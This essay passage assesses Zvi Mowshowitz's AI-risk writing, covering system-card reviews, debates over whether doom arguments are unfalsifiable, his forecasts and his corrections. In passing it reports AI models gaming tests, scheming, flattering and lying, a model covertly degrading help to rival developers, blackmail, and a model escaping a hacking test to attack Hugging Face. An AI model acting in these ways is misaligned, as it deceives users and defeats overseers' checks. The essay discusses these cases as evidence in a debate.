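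His June and November judgments on biology appear to conflict. In June he was struck by a trial in which work estimated at 72.5 working days took 16 hours with Mythos 5 and the top two teams were generalists. He concluded that "the real CB-2", meaning the danger that motivated the policy rather than its technical definition, had probably arrived. In November he agreed that a stronger model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both judgments can be true if he meant only the technical definition in November, but he didn't say so.

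Mowshowitz handles the burden of proof better in the September review than he did in "GPT-o1". The model did so well on Anthropic's test of influence campaigns that the test was no longer informative, and the company said that success against real humans remained unproven. Mowshowitz replied that a lab has to treat a model that passes the test as dangerous until the lab can show otherwise. He had applied this rule to scheming in 2024 without stating it as a rule. On cyberattacks he wrote "I don't believe Anthropic", then pointed out that the company was applying the stricter safeguards anyway, so the disagreement made little practical difference. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI had largely acted responsibly in such decisions so far.

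His language in November was less restrained. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is a good reason to question Anthropic's decision on its research threshold. But Mowshowitz headed his objection "We Are Being Gaslit", which accuses the company of trying to mislead people, and the estimate can't show that it was.

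He was more even-handed in June about a worse mistake by Anthropic. The company had announced that in a narrow set of cases Fable would give less help to people developing rival frontier models, without telling them. Mowshowitz explained Anthropic's reasoning that a visible block helps attackers learn what triggers it. But he argued that the secrecy was unacceptable even if it affected only 0.03% of queries, because far more users would wonder whether the model was sabotaging their work. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, and the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) has an entry on the change dated two days after release. Mowshowitz graded the reversal A+ and the explanation B-.

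## Could anything change his mind, and what has?

A writer can grade individual system cards fairly and still hold a general view of AI that no system card could change. Several critics of AI-risk arguments call predictions of doom unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. Barnett and colleagues, including the two Mechanize founders from Patel's podcast, made this criticism at length in their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They never mention Mowshowitz, so it applies to him only where he shares the book's arguments.

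### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster because they think current training methods give AIs alien preferences. Barnett and colleagues want that theory to predict something about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a superintelligence that has already turned on people.

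The charge is strongest against how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the behaviour of existing models. They list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say their theory predicts, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They consider good behaviour weak evidence because companies repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would lead us to suspect any colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of trying to poison us.

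It can be reasonable to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour. Companies train their models to be friendly, so bad behaviour that survives the training is stronger evidence. But good behaviour is still evidence, and anyone who counts the blackmail should say how much weight they give to good behaviour.

Mowshowitz is a less extreme target. He called the book overconfident, did not endorse its central demand that everyone stop building superintelligence, and thought alignment somewhat less difficult than it claims. He also thinks smaller measures could help. But he shares its view that people will get only one try. In a 2026 guide for new subscribers, he still says that everyone will die unless people solve a set of "impossibly hard problems on the first try".

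Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between an AI too weak to resist control and one that can destroy humanity. They compare the stage in between to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time at that stage, when people can notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

In a September 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, Mowshowitz answered that today's models cheat in silly ways, such as writing code that just returns "true" to pass a test, and people catch them. A capable enough model, he said, would cheat only when it could predict that nobody would find out. He therefore expects safeguards to seem adequate until they fail at about the same time.

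If he is right, good behaviour by a very capable model is weak evidence of alignment, since a skilled schemer would behave well too. That leaves the evidence from weaker models, which he said had turned out reasonably friendly, but by accident. He also counted flattering chatbots and deluded users as a success for his side, which had always said that AI would cause strange outcomes nobody intended. He admitted that people could call this "a cheat", because any surprise then confirms the theory.

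It is a bit of a cheat. His stronger point was that for years he had argued that companies' safety frameworks should cover extreme persuasion.

### Can the end be easier to predict than the path?

Barnett had made a similar argument in an earlier LessWrong comment about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization. He put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and thought several people there put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone whose model of the world supports that much confidence should also be able to make new predictions about the years before the disaster, so that others can check the model.

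Yudkowsky replies that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps to them. Commenters on LessWrong offered two examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. People also know that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat a human player, even though they can't predict its moves.

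Barnett agreed that such cases exist, but objected that chemists, for example, have strong evidence that a reaction will settle into a particular state, and that he had seen no comparable argument about AI. The chess example also assumes that humans and AIs are playing a two-sided game that only one can win. Both examples depend on past observations, since physicists have watched many atoms decay and Stockfish has won many games, but there are no past observations of superintelligence.

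Another commenter suggested a fairer standard: a theory of doom should predict something about the years beforehand, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will appear in the sky before it hits.

### The green sky

Another reply is that optimists have the same problem. One commenter argued that a theory is unfalsifiable only in relation to a rival that makes the same predictions, which makes the rival unfalsifiable too. Someone who expects powerful AI and no catastrophe may expect the same observations as a pessimist in every year before the predicted catastrophe.

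A second commenter objected with three theories that start from the same unspecified premises:

- X: the premises are true, and therefore the sky is green.
- Y: the premises are true, and therefore the sky is not green.
- Z: the premises are true, and therefore the sky could be green or not.

Looking at the sky will refute either X or Y, but nothing can refute Z. Z still makes different predictions from X and Y, so it can be unfalsifiable in the ordinary sense without being equivalent to either. Barnett was using "unfalsifiable" in this sense.

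The first commenter answered that people always judge Z against some rival, even if they don't name it. If the rival says the premises are false and the sky could be any colour, looking up settles nothing. If the rival says the premises are false and the sky is blue, looking up does help. Suppose someone thinks Z and this second rival equally likely, and Z gives a blue sky a 50% chance. After they see a blue sky, the probability of Z falls from one half to

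(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

A theory that rules nothing out can therefore still lose credibility to one that makes a more specific prediction. This helps Barnett more than the commenter probably intended, because a theory that allows for both friendly and unfriendly chatbots loses a little credibility to any rival that predicted friendly ones.

The first commenter shows that a confident forecast of a good outcome can be just as hard to check in advance as a forecast of doom, and the second shows that vagueness is still a fault. Neither argument is a reason to believe in a 70% chance of doom. If two theories predict the same observations, those observations can't favour one over the other, so any confidence has to come from elsewhere.

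Someone else in the discussion pointed out that, by probability theory, if seeing a piece of evidence would make a theory more likely, not seeing it must make the theory less likely. So people who have become more pessimistic because of what they saw ought to be able to say what evidence would have made them less so.

### What he says would move him

In *The Crux List* (2023), Mowshowitz collected hundreds of questions whose answers could change a person's estimate of the risk, and on which he was very unsure or others strongly disagreed with him. Some bear directly on Barnett's complaint. One is whether an absence of warning shots, meaning smaller AI failures before a big one, would be strong evidence that there is little to worry about. Another is whether alignment techniques that work on current models will fail on smarter ones.

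He doesn't answer the questions there or say how far any answer would move him, and he writes that "there is no compact central disagreement". He told a commenter that many of the questions probably weren't crucial, but that each was something people had relied on in arguments or that could change his own model. This may well be how he thinks, but it isn't much use to a critic, who could persuade him on ten of the questions and still have no idea what p(doom) to expect from him.

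He was more specific about policy in August 2026, when asked on The Cognitive Revolution at what point he would call for a global pause. He said he would want to slow or pause development if companies were about to automate AI research on a large scale, so that AIs were improving their own successors. He would also want to do so if misuse in biology or hacking became so dangerous that releasing better models to defenders first could not contain it. Outsiders can roughly check both conditions. His November disagreement with Anthropic, over whether it had crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research, suggests he thinks the first is getting close.

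In the same interview, Mowshowitz explained why the kind of good news that had reassured the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, would not be enough. Davidad's p(doom) had fallen from around 70% to under 5%, and the host described his reasoning. Davidad thinks that training models on written principles makes them good, while heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks, makes them bad. He expects the market to push companies towards training on principles.

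Mowshowitz also puts much of his hope in that method, but he thinks Claude's record shows the method's limits. He doesn't expect every company to adopt the better technique just because it is better. He doesn't trust the market either, since many users loved GPT-4o, an extreme flatterer, and kept using o3 because it was so capable, even though it lied.

He added that a 95% chance of solving alignment doesn't make p(doom) 5%. It only means that p(doom) is at least 5%:

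P(doom) = P(doom | aligned) × 0.95 + P(doom | not aligned) × 0.05

This assumes a misaligned superintelligence always means doom. The first term can be large if, as he fears, AIs that do what their owners want still compete for resources and push humans aside. For p(doom) to stay at 70% with alignment that likely, P(doom | aligned) would have to be about 68%, so a critic might do better to argue with him about what happens after alignment succeeds.

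### His p(doom) and his forecasts

In September 2025 the host of The Cognitive Revolution recalled that Mowshowitz's p(doom) had been 70% and asked if it had come down. Mowshowitz said it had gone up slightly, but not enough to call it 80%. The United States was moving towards selling more advanced chips to China and was obstructing wind and solar power, and he saw growing evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less aligned. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, also seemed somewhat further away, which favoured a lower estimate.

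So he does weigh news in both directions. But he gives his p(doom) to only one significant figure, so only a large change would show. Two of his three reasons for pessimism were about American policy, which would not help test his views about how AI behaves.

His expectations about timing had changed much more. Over about four months he had cut his probability of AGI arriving in 2025 by a factor of ten or more, and had lowered it considerably for 2026 and 2027 but hardly at all for 2030. He said his very short timelines had depended on the chance of another leap like the arrival of reasoning models, and none had come. He thought OpenAI would not have used the name GPT-5 for an ordinary improvement if it had something much better in reserve.

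He was less impressed than the host by the gold-medal scores that AI models had just earned at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said that only one of the six problems was truly hard that year, and none of the models scored a point on it. Full marks on the other five were exactly enough for gold. He was right about the scoring, but the medals now look like a better sign of later progress than he suggested. Eight months later, AI had solved nine open Erdős problems.

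| Forecast | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No GPT-6-sized jump from OpenAI in 2025 | September 2025 | Correct |
| More reinforcement learning will make models less aligned unless someone acts | September 2025 | Hard to score without an agreed measure |
| About a 5% chance of a serious biological incident within 12 months | August 2026 | Open until August 2027 |
| His post on the 2023 UK AI summit will stay relevant for a while | 2023 | By 2026 he thought the summits had essentially failed |

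The biology forecast is testable, but a year without an incident would provide little evidence about it. Mowshowitz wondered whether a world with a 5% risk would look any different from one with a 0.5% risk. A year without an incident would lower the odds of the higher figure against the lower one by less than 5% (multiplying them by 0.95/0.995), while an incident would raise them tenfold.

He had more evidence in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August he told The Cognitive Revolution that the incident was a total victory for LessWrong, in the sense that everything was going the way people there had predicted. He admitted to being surprised only that OpenAI had left internet access inside the supposedly closed environment.

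Barnett asked for an event that pessimists had expected to see before doom, and an AI escaping from a test is close to that. The escape is weaker evidence for alien motives, because Barnett and colleagues already accepted that future AIs might cheat to get a reward, as current ones do. A model that takes a hacking test much too far also fits that view.

### The SB 1047 bet

In 2024 Mowshowitz argued with Logan Zoellner in LessWrong comments about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. Zoellner feared that officials would use it to restrict what models could output. Mowshowitz answered that the state or federal supreme court would rule that "the law says what it says", and that he would happily bet on it.

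Zoellner replied that a court could read a phrase like "other grave harms to public safety and security" broadly without ignoring the text. He expected most of the effect to come from official guidance that made companies cautious, so he suggested betting instead that the bill's oversight board would issue "best practices" covering topics such as misinformation and deceptive images.

Mowshowitz called this a much weaker claim, since non-binding guidance is not the same as a judge holding a company liable. Zoellner replied, "Worth noticing that you aren't taking the bet," and asked Mowshowitz to add a note to his article saying that the board might have a chilling effect on speech.

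Mowshowitz was right that the claims were different, and turning down the second bet didn't mean backing out of the first. But he could have said how likely he thought such guidance was, since that was Zoellner's worry. His own bet wasn't very risky either, because a supreme court would have taken years to rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither bet could have been settled.

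### Corrections and changed views

Many of the corrections Mowshowitz acknowledges are small. When a reader told him that OpenAI's model was called "o1", not "GPT-o1", he fixed the name throughout and blamed OpenAI for choosing such a bad one. He did not change his argument about the model's scheming.

He made a larger mistake about compute thresholds, which are cut-offs based on the computing power used to train a model. He read the figures in someone else's post as proposals when they were only examples. He conceded the point and was sad not to have realized it. He also advised putting a warning beside every such figure, because people would treat the examples as proposals anyway.

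In the August 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he narrowed his claim that the model in the Hugging Face attack knew nobody wanted this. Asked what he meant, he said the model would have given the right answer if someone had asked, but had never stopped to consider the question. His concession to Pressman and his longer list of e/acc positions are corrections of about the same size, and they concern other people's views more than his own.

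Examples of Mowshowitz revising his own views in writing are harder to find. He said he no longer endorsed quite everything in an older post that he still linked to often, although its core messages still seemed true to him. A reader asked which parts he had given up. Without an answer, readers can learn little from the remark except to read the post with some care.

Mowshowitz was more specific in the 2026 guide, where he reviewed 11 AI posts he had recommended in 2023. He had called President Biden's executive order the most important American government action on AI up to that time, but in the guide he wrote that the order and the international summits had essentially failed. He also said that responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous, had turned into something very different. These are real changes, but they concern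 politics and company policy. He still stands by "The Dial of Progress", his 2023 explanation of why well-meaning people oppose anything that might slow AI down.
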